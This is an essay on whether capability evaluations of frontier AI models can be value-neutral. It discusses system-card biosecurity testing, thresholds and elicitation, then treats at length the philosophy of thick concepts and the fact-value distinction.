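# Whether Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models Can Be Value-Neutral

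## What capability evaluations are and what "value-neutral" could mean

A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some track progress in coding or mathematics. Others measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and developers consult those results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

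A value-neutral test would report only what a model can and cannot do, and leave the question of how to respond to ethics or politics. But evaluators report their results in words like "capability", "reasoning", "competence" and "dangerous", which may imply judgments about what is good, successful or harmful. If they do, it is not obvious that the facts can be separated from the judgments. Philosophers of science have argued about this for over a century, mostly about the social and medical sciences, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI.

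### From a task to a decision

The most familiar capability evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that evaluators can compare models. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) divide such tests into parts. Besides the task, these are the system under test, which includes the tools and computing budget the model gets; the criteria for a good answer, such as correctness or coherence; and the metric, the formula that turns performance on a criterion into a number. Often there is also a baseline, a reference score from people or another model. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators against confusing the criterion with the metric, because they could then no longer ask whether the number is a good stand-in for the quality they cared about.

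In tests for dangerous capabilities, a danger threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Uplift is how much access to a model raises people's chance of completing a task. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

All of these were part of Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A system card, or model report, is the public document in which a developer describes its safety testing. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

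Nobody can test that directly by giving volunteers a model and seeing whether they build a weapon, so Anthropic chose narrower tasks that bear on the threshold. One was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. Anthropic used the average score of human experts, 0.221, as its baseline and counts any model that reaches it as showing notable capability. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had scored 0.55 and 0.59. Because all three exceed the baseline, it no longer distinguishes between recent models.

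A model with safety training may refuse a question about viruses that it could have answered, so its score understates its ability. For several of these tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Similarly, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio covers several variants of the model underlying OpenAI's newest flagship, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. Readers often have trouble judging how well such testing elicited a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed parts of every report it compared.

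Anthropic had evidence besides the VCT. On two longer virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the company's threshold of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Specialists also rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two put the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, and a trial comparing a group that uses the model with one that doesn't would be closer to the definition of uplift. It would also be closer to the question that CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking, which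 is what risk the model adds to the tools an actor already has.

From this mixture Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1, and treated the model as if it had crossed it. It applied automatic real-time filters to conversations, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter safeguards, while vetted users could apply for Mythos 5.1.

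The result of 0.58 still depended on human judgment. People had to choose virology as a subject to test, set the expert average as the threshold, weigh a high score against a poor one, and decide which protections the result warranted.

### Seven ways for values to enter

Values can enter a science in very different ways, some of which don't affect its findings, so their presence in this process doesn't settle whether capability evaluations can be value-neutral. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova distinguishes the ways that non-cognitive values can enter. These include moral, political and aesthetic values, as well as prudential values, which concern what is good for a person.

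Cognitive values, by contrast, are the qualities that make a theory good as a piece of understanding. Lacey (2002), in *The ways in which the sciences are and are not value free*, lists empirical adequacy (roughly, fit with the data), explanatory power and consistency with other theories as examples. A researcher who draws a curve through scattered points must trade simplicity against accuracy, which is a value judgment of a sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, most philosophers regard it as benign because they take such qualities as signs that a theory is true.

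The first item on Alexandrova's list is the reason for doing research at all. People evaluate AI models because they value knowing what the models can do and being able to act on that knowledge. Governments, for instance, want evidence before they intervene. Knowing this motive doesn't let anyone predict a model's score.

Values also affect which capabilities developers test and which they set formal thresholds for, because these choices depend on someone's view of which harms matter most. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers dual-use abilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has headings for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement, but none for manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability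 Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers on each danger, includes one developer that tests cyber abilities without any formal threshold for them.

Ethics also limits which experiments evaluators can run, so tests of biological skill use harmless stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign "proxy" organisms. Anthropic had teams of biologists plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Such limits can make the evidence less direct, which is a real drawback, but they do not add a moral standard to the result.

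A fourth route exists when the evidence cannot decide between two theories. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes such a case. On one RNA design task, the model had a budget of a million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had received between two and ten times as many resources. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators did not draw it out. An evaluator might choose between these explanations by asking which is safer to believe. The reviewers instead sought more evidence, asking Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changes as the budget rises.

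Values can also affect how much evidence people demand. Alexandrova points out that fairly weak evidence can be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because ignoring a real danger would be such a grave mistake. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, where each mistake has its own consequences.

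The sixth item is wishful thinking and fraud, which nobody defends. For example, a company that wants to launch on schedule might publish only the reassuring evaluation runs. Carro and colleagues list selective reporting among the things that could mislead governments.

Alexandrova is most interested in the last route, through the definition of the thing measured. To test the claim that long commutes lower well-being, for example, someone must first define well-being, which requires a view about what makes a life go well. She calls such claims "mixed" because they are empirical, but defining at least one of their variables involves a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. The wording of CB-1 also seems to require such judgments, about how much help is "significant" and which damages are catastrophic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar phrase, "dangerous technology",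 as its example of a description that is also a value judgment.

### Autonomy, impartiality and neutrality

Since values enter by several routes, "value-free" can mean several things. The standard division comes from the philosopher Hugh Lacey. Autonomy means that no outside influence directs what scientists study. Impartiality means that scientists accept theories only on the basis of the data and cognitive values. Neutrality means that scientific claims neither presuppose nor support non-cognitive value judgments.

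That wording of neutrality is Alexandrova's summary of Lacey, whose own usage is broader. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of his 1999 book *Is Science Value Free?*, Lacey defines neutrality by use, so that for any viable set of values, science should offer some theories that people can apply to further it. The two ideas differ because a virology score might rest on no value judgment and still be useful mainly to people who worry about biological weapons. Alexandrova's version is the relevant one for asking whether an evaluation is purely descriptive or also evaluative, because that depends on the content of the claim.

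The word "support" in it also needs care, because a finding can have obvious practical consequences without breaching neutrality. Miroslav Vacura (2018), in *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science*, considers the finding that smoking seriously damages health. Anyone who already accepts that people should look after their health can infer that they should not smoke, but that "should" comes from what they already accept, not from the finding. Similarly, if a trial found that a model doubled novices' success at growing a virus, nearly everyone would want safeguards, but only because they already think that biological weapons are terrible.

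AI evaluation plainly lacks autonomy, since companies pay for much of it and choose many of the topics. In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, Lacey (1999) argues that no science can be fully autonomous and that this need not damage a science's authority. Suppose one researcher asks how to get the largest harvest of a crop, and another asks how to grow it so that everyone in the region eats well and the land stays healthy. Lacey accepts that their social values led them to different questions and methods, but holds that once the research is under way, only data and cognitive values may decide which answer to accept. Similarly, a laboratory's fears may lead it to test virology before persuasion, but they should not affect which answers it marks correct.

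Lacey's scheme depends on distinguishing cognitive values from other values, and not everyone thinks this is possible. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argues that even simplicity and consistency involve political assumptions. If she is right, impartiality is a problem for science in general, not only for AI evaluation, because nobody could separate the permitted values from the forbidden ones. Vacura, who is sympathetic to value-free science, concedes that philosophers' lists of cognitive values differ and that the general definition remains unclear. Even so, some values are easy to classify, such as fit with the data, which is cognitive, and dread of a pandemic, which is not.

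### The exact question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Max Weber, divides research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the results. Hardly anyone denies that values affect the first and last stages, so the dispute is about the middle two. The value-neutrality thesis holds that scientists could, at least in principle, keep non-cognitive values out of these two stages. The value-free ideal holds that they should do so as far as they can. The ideal makes little sense unless the thesis is at least partly true, so the first question is whether the thesis is true.

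The question for capability evaluations is whether evaluators can establish what a model can do without relying on moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgments, either in defining what they measure or in setting the standard of evidence for accepting a result.

The part about definitions concerns Lacey's neutrality, and the part about evidence concerns his impartiality. A person may answer the two parts differently. Alexandrova observes that a mixed claim would stay value-laden even if scientists removed every moral consideration from their standards of evidence. In *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview with 3:16, she calls neutrality "hopeless" for the social, environmental and medical sciences. Lacey rejects the blanket claim that science is free of values but still defends impartiality against objections, most recently in *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities* (2018).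 In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Kevin Elliott reports realising that he might be rejecting one version of the ideal while keeping others.

The two sides will probably disagree about a small example in OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life sciences model. The addendum lists medicinal chemistry under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". Under "Preparedness Evaluations", its heading for dangers, it lists a test of predicting how the protein shell of a virus called AAV will package its contents, although gene therapists use the same virus to deliver treatments. Someone who thinks values can be separated out will say that the heading only classifies the test and that the score would be the same under either one. Someone who thinks they can't will ask why these predictions, scored in this way, count as one ability worth naming, and whether anybody could have picked them out without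 the danger in mind.

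## Thick concepts and how to tell whether a word expresses one

The dispute over the AAV test is an instance of a much older one about whether a word can describe and evaluate something at the same time. Philosophers usually argue about this using everyday moral words. Someone who calls an act "wrong" condemns it but says almost nothing about what happened, whereas someone who calls it "cruel" both condemns it and tells the listener that somebody probably suffered.

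"Good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" express thin concepts, which evaluate a thing but barely describe it. "Cruel", "selfish" and "generous" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that people who call an act selfish normally think it bad in some way, but that not every bad act is selfish. The person must also have put their own interests ahead of someone else's.

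Thick concepts need not be moral. The usual examples include "gullible", "open-minded", "shrewd", "imprudent", and aesthetic words such as "banal". So "competence" or "reasoning" could express a thick concept even if nobody uses the word to make a moral judgment.

### Williams and Hare

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that he characterised such concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether a remark was cruel depends on what someone said and to whom, so the facts guide the use of "cruel". Anyone who realises that a remark would be cruel also usually has a reason not to make it.

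The "usually" is Williams's own, and it seems to be needed, because thick words bear on action only loosely. Willemsen, in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, describes two surveys she ran with Judith Martens. In one, participants read about Sally, who is listing points for and against an option and writes that taking it would be, for example, cruel or friendly. They thought that thick words counted strongly for or against the option, while purely descriptive words did not. But in the other survey, participants saw little contradiction in calling Jim's behaviour cruel while denying any suggestion that he should have acted differently.

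The difference between thin and thick concepts may be one of degree. Williams thought that thin concepts guide action without being guided by the world, but that probably draws the contrast too sharply. People who believe in objective moral facts think that the use of "good" also depends on how the world is. Even "ought" may be slightly descriptive, because if nobody ought to do the impossible, the word applies only to what a person can do.

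R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in *The Language of Morals* (1952) between primarily evaluative words, such as "good", and secondarily evaluative ones. He later matched the two groups with thin and thick terms. Hare thought a speaker could keep the description in "rude" but drop the condemnation by saying the word in a certain tone of voice or putting it in quotation marks. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is possible.

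### Words that resemble thick terms

"A good knife" combines evaluation with description, since a good knife is one that cuts well. But the knife is good relative to a standard, which the speaker need not care about. Eklund (2014) observes in *Thickness and Evaluation* that something can be good for realising the aims of Nazism, without that counting in its favour. People who call someone generous seem to mean more than this, namely that the person has a merit that counts for something even if other considerations outweigh it. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this difference is.

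Slurs also describe and evaluate, but they usually have neutral counterparts. A speaker who says "German" instead of "kraut" loses only the contempt, whereas "rude" has no ready neutral synonym. In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén add a test using the verb "find". "I find Mick lewd" is natural English, but "I find Klaus a kraut" and "I find this dish vegetarian" are not. They conclude that "find" requires an evaluation as part of the main content of what follows, which "lewd" provides and the slur does not.

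Some words have pleasant or unpleasant associations without expressing an evaluation. Most people like sunshine, for example, but "sunny" only describes the weather. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) separate such adjectives from thick and thin ones by searching large collections of text for the modifiers "truly" and "really", which often emphasise an evaluation.

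Dual character concepts are the hardest to tell apart from thick ones. The standard example is "artist", which has two independent criteria. A person can meet the descriptive criterion by making sculptures for a living, and the evaluative one by living up to what an artist ought to be. A bored professional may meet only the first, and a devoted amateur only the second. "Courageous" doesn't divide in this way, because nobody counts as courageous in any ordinary sense without facing some risk. An alternative explanation is that "artist" has two meanings, so it expresses two concepts and neither has a dual character.

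### Where the evaluation might be

Everyone in the debate accepts that a person who calls Nancy generous normally praises her. They disagree about how the praise gets across.

In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle (2013) defends the most common view, that the praise conveyed by a word like "generous" is part of its literal meaning. On this view, "Nancy is generous" entails that Nancy is good in a way, much as "Jack is a bachelor" entails that Jack is unmarried.

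The praise could instead be a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted without asserting. A person who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes it for granted that they joined. As Felka and Franzén explain, Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic treat "generous" this way. On their account, a speaker who calls Nancy generous asserts that she gives without expecting anything back, and takes for granted that such giving is good.

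An implicature is something a speaker suggests without literally saying it. Some implicatures come from conventions about particular words. For example, the "but" in "tall but agile" suggests a contrast that "and" would not. Others depend on the conversation. If Ann asks Bob whether he is coming to a party and he says he has to work, she will gather that he isn't coming.

Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the Stanford entry, argues instead in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that a word like "lewd" can convey disapproval even if its meaning contains none. Bedke (2014), in a review with the same title, explains how. Suppose that only people who disapprove of sexual explicitness use the word "lewd", and that everyone knows this. Then anyone who calls a show lewd will convey disapproval. Väyrynen calls this disapproval "not at issue" because the main point of the remark is what the show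 was like, and the disapproval stays in the background unless somebody objects to it.

### What this means for facts and values

If evaluation is part of the meaning of thick words, they challenge the view that no value judgment follows from facts alone. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must be rude, because of what "rude" means. If "rude" also means bad in some way, a value judgment follows from that factual description.

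The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this reasoning on "lewd". If something is an overt sexual display, it would follow that it is lewd and therefore bad in a way. But many people accept that a show is sexually explicit and see nothing bad about it, apparently without contradicting themselves. Foot could reply that the show is still lewd even if they avoid the word, just as a prune is still a prune when someone who dislikes that word insists on "dried plum". This reply defends the inference from "overt sexual display" to "lewd", but not the one from "lewd" to "bad in a way".

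On Väyrynen's account, people who see nothing wrong with a show can still agree that it is lewd, because they can accept the word as a true description and reject only the disapproval that usually accompanies it. The description is then separable from the evaluation, so thick words give no reason to doubt the distinction between factual and evaluative language. This would support the view that capability evaluations can be value-neutral. A loaded word in a system card would affect only the tone, which readers could disregard while keeping the finding. The inseparable view, on which a thick concept fuses description and evaluation, requires the evaluation to be part of the word's meaning.

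Eklund argues that Väyrynen's thesis is only about words and leaves open what the properties behind them are like. Perhaps nobody could have first picked out lewdness without a prudish outlook, but other people could still learn the word from the prudes and use it correctly, just as anyone who overhears the name "Bob" can go on to talk about Bob. This possibility preserves part of John McDowell's anti-disentangling argument, that nobody could learn to apply an evaluative concept to new cases without grasping its evaluative point. It also resembles the worry that only someone with the danger in mind would have treated the AAV predictions as a single ability.

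### Four tests

Anyone can check these accounts by making up sentences and noticing which ones sound wrong. The simplest test is to deny the evaluation directly. "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, and so, to most people, does "Isolde is chaste, but I don't mean that she is good in any way". Ordinary conversational implicatures can be denied without contradiction. If Bob says that he has to work, he implies that he will miss the party, but he can easily add that he doesn't mean that. So the praise in "chaste" is not an ordinary conversational implicature. Kyle adds that such implicatures can also be stated without redundancy, as in "Some students attended, but not all", whereas it is redundant to say that Nancy is generous and also good in a way.

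An obvious objection is that Ebenezer Scrooge, who despises generosity, could say that Nancy is generous and not good in any way. Kyle answers that "good in a way" depends on context. A bus clerk can truly say there isn't any way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, meaning by bus, while a petrol station clerk can truly say there is. Similarly, the ways of being good that matter in Scrooge's conversation may not include generosity. The answer is ingenious, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because Kyle uses the oddness of such sentences as a guide to which contexts the theory covers.

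Another test is whether a sentence still conveys the evaluation when the speaker uses the word without applying it to anything. A speaker can say "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" or "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan" without calling Isolde chaste, yet people who reject the sexual morality behind the word avoid all three sentences. Oscar Wilde similarly declined to say whether a story was blasphemous, on the grounds that the word was not one of his. Literal content doesn't normally carry over in this way, since a person who says that a show isn't expensive hasn't implied that it is. Presuppositions do carry over, as does background material of Väyrynen's kind, so the test seems to provide evidence against treating the evaluation as part of the word's literal meaning.

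There are two good replies. Felka and Franzén point out that someone who thinks nobody is lewd could say that, which would be more informative than saying that Mick isn't lewd. By choosing the weaker statement, the speaker suggests that some people are lewd, and that suggestion is what the objector dislikes. Eklund imagines a person who rejects all talk of good and bad as the product of a corrupt ideology. That person would avoid the question "Is giving to charity good?" for the same reason that others avoid "Is Isolde chaste?", but hardly anyone would conclude that "good" is not evaluative in meaning. Eklund's case seems to me more damaging to the test, since a word can pass it and still have an evaluation in its literal meaning.

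A milder test has the speaker suspend the evaluation indirectly instead of denying it. A speaker might say, "Whether or not it's a good thing, I can truthfully and neutrally call Isolde chaste." If praise were part of the meaning, this should sound as bad as "Whether or not he's married, I can truthfully call Tom a bachelor." Väyrynen thinks such sentences are acceptable, at least in a suitable context. Bedke is less sure, because a similar sentence about "lewd" sounds improper to him. He suspects that when these sentences succeed, the speaker may be departing from the rules of the language to make a point. He also thinks it significant that only such roundabout wording works, since a background suggestion should be easier to cancel.

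The last test is reversal of valence, in which a word normally used to praise is used to criticise, or the other way round. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for someone whose main job is dispensing hospitality. "Lewd" is usually a criticism, but someone who enjoyed a carnival might complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that it will be next year. Such reversals are weak evidence against an evaluative meaning, because people can use a word to convey something other than what it means, and a word's meaning might also allow for different evaluations in different contexts. Väyrynen (2011) accepts in *Thick Concepts and Variability* that this evidence is weak, even though strong evidence would support his own view.

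All four methods test whether a word expresses an overall verdict on whatever it applies to. They can miss an embedded evaluation, which is a value judgment inside the descriptive part of a definition. Suppose that courage means accepting a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Someone who refused to praise courage would still have to decide which goals are good before calling anyone courageous. A word that seems neutral on every test may therefore still depend on values.

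### What surveys have found

Philosophers long relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead gave the direct denial test to native English speakers and analysed the answers of 779 of them. Each participant read one type of sentence, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker had contradicted herself. The thick words, six negative and six positive, described either a person's character or their behaviour. For comparison, other participants rated sentences that cancelled a conversational implicature, or that denied a literal entailment by calling something a couch but not a piece of furniture.

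| Type of sentence | Average contradiction rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Denies a literal entailment | 7.33 |
| Negative thick word, behaviour | 7.29 |
| Negative thick word, character | 7.21 |
| Positive thick word, character | 6.22 |
| Positive thick word, behaviour | 5.98 |
| Cancels a conversational implicature that holds across most contexts | 3.04 |
| Cancels a conversational implicature that depends on the context | 2.70 |

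Thick words scored much closer to literal entailments than to conversational implicatures. Negative thick words were statistically indistinguishable from the entailments, but positive ones were clearly easier to cancel. For behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" scored 5.12.

Willemsen and Reuter take the results to favour an evaluative meaning. The results show more securely that the evaluation is not a conversational implicature, since Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that a presupposition or a conventional implicature would also be hard to cancel. They attribute the conversational view to Väyrynen, but in his Stanford entry he denies that the evaluation is an implicature, because speakers can't cancel it directly. Their survey also left out words about religion and sexual morality, such as "chaste" and "lewd", whose values not everyone shares.

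In a commentary published with Willemsen's essay, Cepollaro warns that both sides can explain the results. Defenders of an evaluative meaning can say that participants charitably gave the odder sentences a non-literal reading, which lowered the ratings. Their opponents can say that the evaluation is only a habit of use, though so regular that people struggle to ignore it. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's emotional charge and the words that usually occur near it both predict how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation. This fits the habit explanation, although people presumably learn literal meanings from patterns of use too.

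Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation of the gap between positive and negative words in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*. They asked 700 people about speakers who used a word and then added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." For positive thick words, the average rating was 4.90, near the middle of the scale, but most answers were near the two ends, which suggests that people understand these words in two ways. The researchers think this is because people expect a minimum of decency from each other. A cashier who gives the right change is honest, but hardly anyone would praise her for it. In a further experiment, participants heard little praise in a positive word when the behaviour only met expectations, and much more when it exceeded them.

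*The polarity effect of evaluative language* reports the same asymmetry for the thin words "good" and "bad". Since "good" is clearly evaluative, the fact that speakers can cancel a word's praise doesn't show that the word is purely descriptive. This limits what the test could show about "competent" or "capable", which are positive if they are evaluative at all.

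## Whether description and evaluation can be pulled apart

Even if "cruel" condemns an act as part of its literal meaning, that meaning could still have two parts, a description of the act and a verdict on it, which a careful speaker could state separately. On the inseparable view, the meaning has no such parts, and anyone who tried to keep only the description could no longer tell which acts are cruel. The best-known argument for this view is McDowell's, which concerns what a person must understand to use such a word correctly.

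### McDowell's outsider

McDowell published the argument in 1981 as an attack on non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval instead of stating facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, explains that McDowell took non-cognitivists to divide the use of a value word into two steps. On this account, a speaker detects a feature that exists whether or not anybody values it, and then adopts an attitude towards it. With "courageous", the speaker would notice a certain kind of behaviour and then approve of it.

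McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who watches its members use their word for it. The outsider neither shares their admiration for the acts they call by that word nor tries to make sense of it. McDowell doubts that such an outsider could always learn to predict how the members will apply the word to new cases. If the word picked out a feature that the acts have regardless of whether anyone admires them, the outsider could learn to spot that feature and predict the members' use of the word while ignoring their admiration.

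The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. If someone can split an evaluative concept into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same cases, then a person could master which cases the concept covers without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody can master which cases it covers without understanding its evaluative point.
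3. Therefore nobody can split the concept in this way.

"Master" here means applying the word correctly to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes, which takes more than memorising past examples. A person who could not imagine what anybody has against sexual display might memorise a list of shows that people have called lewd, but would have to guess whether a new style of dancing was lewd.

McDowell's outsider is much more detached than an anthropologist. Williams, who connected the argument with thick concepts, accepted that an observer who doesn't share a community's values can still learn to predict how it will use a concept. But he thought the observer must at least "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point".

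Hare thought the outsider would succeed. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities people call kind but doesn't esteem them. Hare thought this person could easily predict that others would call a newcomer with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg objects that Hare has assumed the point in dispute. If what the old and new cases have in common is itself evaluative, the hard-bitten person has nothing to extrapolate from. Hare also wrote as if his opponents thought the outsider had to share the community's values, which McDowell and Williams both deny.

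The misunderstanding is partly their own fault, though. Blomberg points out that they never explained how imaginatively grasping an evaluative point differs from accepting it, if grasping it is more than learning a neutral description. He sees a stand-off between intuitions, but puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare has to be right about every thick concept, while his opponents need only one that an outsider couldn't master.

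### Descriptive equivalence and shapelessness

McDowell's argument bears on thick concepts only if separating their parts requires a description that covers exactly the same cases. The Stanford entry calls the assumption that this is always possible "Descriptive Equivalence". It holds that for every thick term, someone has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description that makes sense on its own and applies to exactly the same things. If this were true of "lewd", the disapproval in the word would make no difference to which shows are lewd.

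The description would not have to be part of the word's meaning. Water is H2O, but people understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that. Similarly, someone might discover that all lewd acts, and no others, share a feature that nobody has in mind when using the word "lewd". An outsider could then use that feature to predict what people will call lewd, so if McDowell is right that outsiders cannot predict this, no such feature exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument is therefore a problem for anyone who believes a matching description exists, even someone who thinks that "chaste" expresses an indivisible concept and merely happens to match a description.

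Hare thought that a neutral tone of voice could turn any evaluative word into a description that applies to the same things. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, calls this "starring" a concept. "Courageous*" would apply to whatever is courageous, without the praise. A natural objection is that the new word depends on the old one, but Millgram distinguishes two kinds of dependence. "Debugging" comes from a word for insects, but a novice programmer can learn it without thinking about insects. By contrast, it is hard to see how anyone could understand "hat-rack" without knowing what a hat is. Critics of starring have to show that "courageous*" is like "hat-rack", and Millgram thinks they have only assumed it.

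He concedes that the technique looks fishy, and McDowell's outsider helps explain why. Someone who already understands courage can apply "courageous*" by asking whether an act is courageous and then withholding the praise. The outsider can't do that, and coining the word doesn't help them work out what to look for.

Shapelessness is a stronger thesis that would explain why they fail. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes the "shape" of a concept as whatever unites the things that fall under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless if nothing non-evaluative unites them. Inventing a non-evaluative term for them wouldn't help, because there would be no shared feature for it to name.

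Roberts's main example is tact. A person can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying in it and drawing attention to themselves. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if the speaker is about to blunder. These acts all involve other people's feelings, but so do many tactless ones.

A concept can cover very different things without being shapeless. Animals differ enormously in their physical make-up, but they share the non-evaluative feature of being animals. Tact can also be shapeless and still depend on the facts. Two worlds that were alike in every non-evaluative respect could still contain exactly the same tactful acts. Whenever one act is tactful and another isn't, the two situations or their surroundings will differ in some factual way, but the difference may not be the same each time.

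The evidence for shapelessness is suggestive at best. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, and why it is so hard to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without mentioning cruelty. But Hare denies that the outsider fails, and Millgram has a more ordinary explanation for why cruelty is hard to define. People mostly coin words when the existing ones won't do, so most words are hard to define in other terms, whether or not they evaluate anything. Roberts admits that there is no conclusive argument for shapelessness, but adds that there is none against it either.

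Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, argues that a concept with a shape would be easier to teach and learn, so most concepts probably have one. Jonathan Dancy, who defends the inseparable view, replied in 1998 that connectionist models, networks that learn from examples instead of stated rules, show that a learner could at least possibly master a shapeless concept. His reply removes a worry about how people learn such concepts, but it may create a problem for McDowell. If a network with no evaluative outlook could learn "cruel" from examples alone, perhaps an outsider could too.

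### The case for fusion

The inseparable view is appealing largely because attempts to state the descriptive part of a thick concept have failed. Hilary Putnam considered the suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causes deep suffering". Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain, but they were not normally being cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. The description wrongly includes the first case and leaves out the second, and readers can tell because they already understand what is bad about cruelty.

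Williams offered a reason to expect this. How people extend a concept to a new case depends on the interest the concept serves, so someone who doesn't see that interest will not see why the new case belongs with the earlier ones.

Simon Kirchin goes further and claims that thick concepts are "as wholly or purely evaluative as thin concepts are", as quoted in *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, a review of his 2017 book in the journal *Mind*. On his account, "kind" differs from "good" in being more specific. He claims that this view makes better sense of thick concepts than the alternative, but not that he has a decisive argument for it.

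Roberts argues that a defender of the inseparable view must believe more than that concepts like tact are shapeless. Someone could say that a tactful act is one that shows concern for people's feelings and is good because of features that come with that concern, while accepting that these features have no non-evaluative shape. This analysis would still separate description from evaluation. To rule it out, the defender must also deny that calling an act tactful is a way of calling it good. On this view, calling an act tactful already evaluates it, but whether its tact is good, bad or neither is a further question.

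This view is hard to accept because most people think that courage is always good in some way and cruelty always bad. Willemsen and Reuter's survey suggests that people do think this way, at least about negative words. Defenders of the view can explain this belief as a strong expectation, but they must then say what makes a concept evaluative, if not a link to good or bad.

The main difficulty for the inseparable view is explaining how a concept without parts can be both descriptive and evaluative. Philosophers in this debate usually define "descriptive" as "non-evaluative", so a concept can't be wholly both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it is fairer to ask defenders of the view what thick concepts such as courage have in common with "red" and "water", and what they have in common with "good". Defenders can answer the first part fairly easily, because "courage" seems to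 pick out a property just as "red" does. They have given several answers to the second part, but each has problems.

Dancy's answer is practical relevance. Water matters to someone stranded in a desert, but explaining why requires mentioning their thirst. Dancy thinks that when courage makes a difference to what someone should do, no such explanation is needed. A person who fully understands the concept can recognise courage and tell what difference it makes in the case at hand. But many philosophers, including Williams, think that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects suitably with their own motivations. If they are right, the relevance of courage needs explaining as much as that of water. It is also doubtful that chastity has any built-in relevance for people who reject the morality behind the word.

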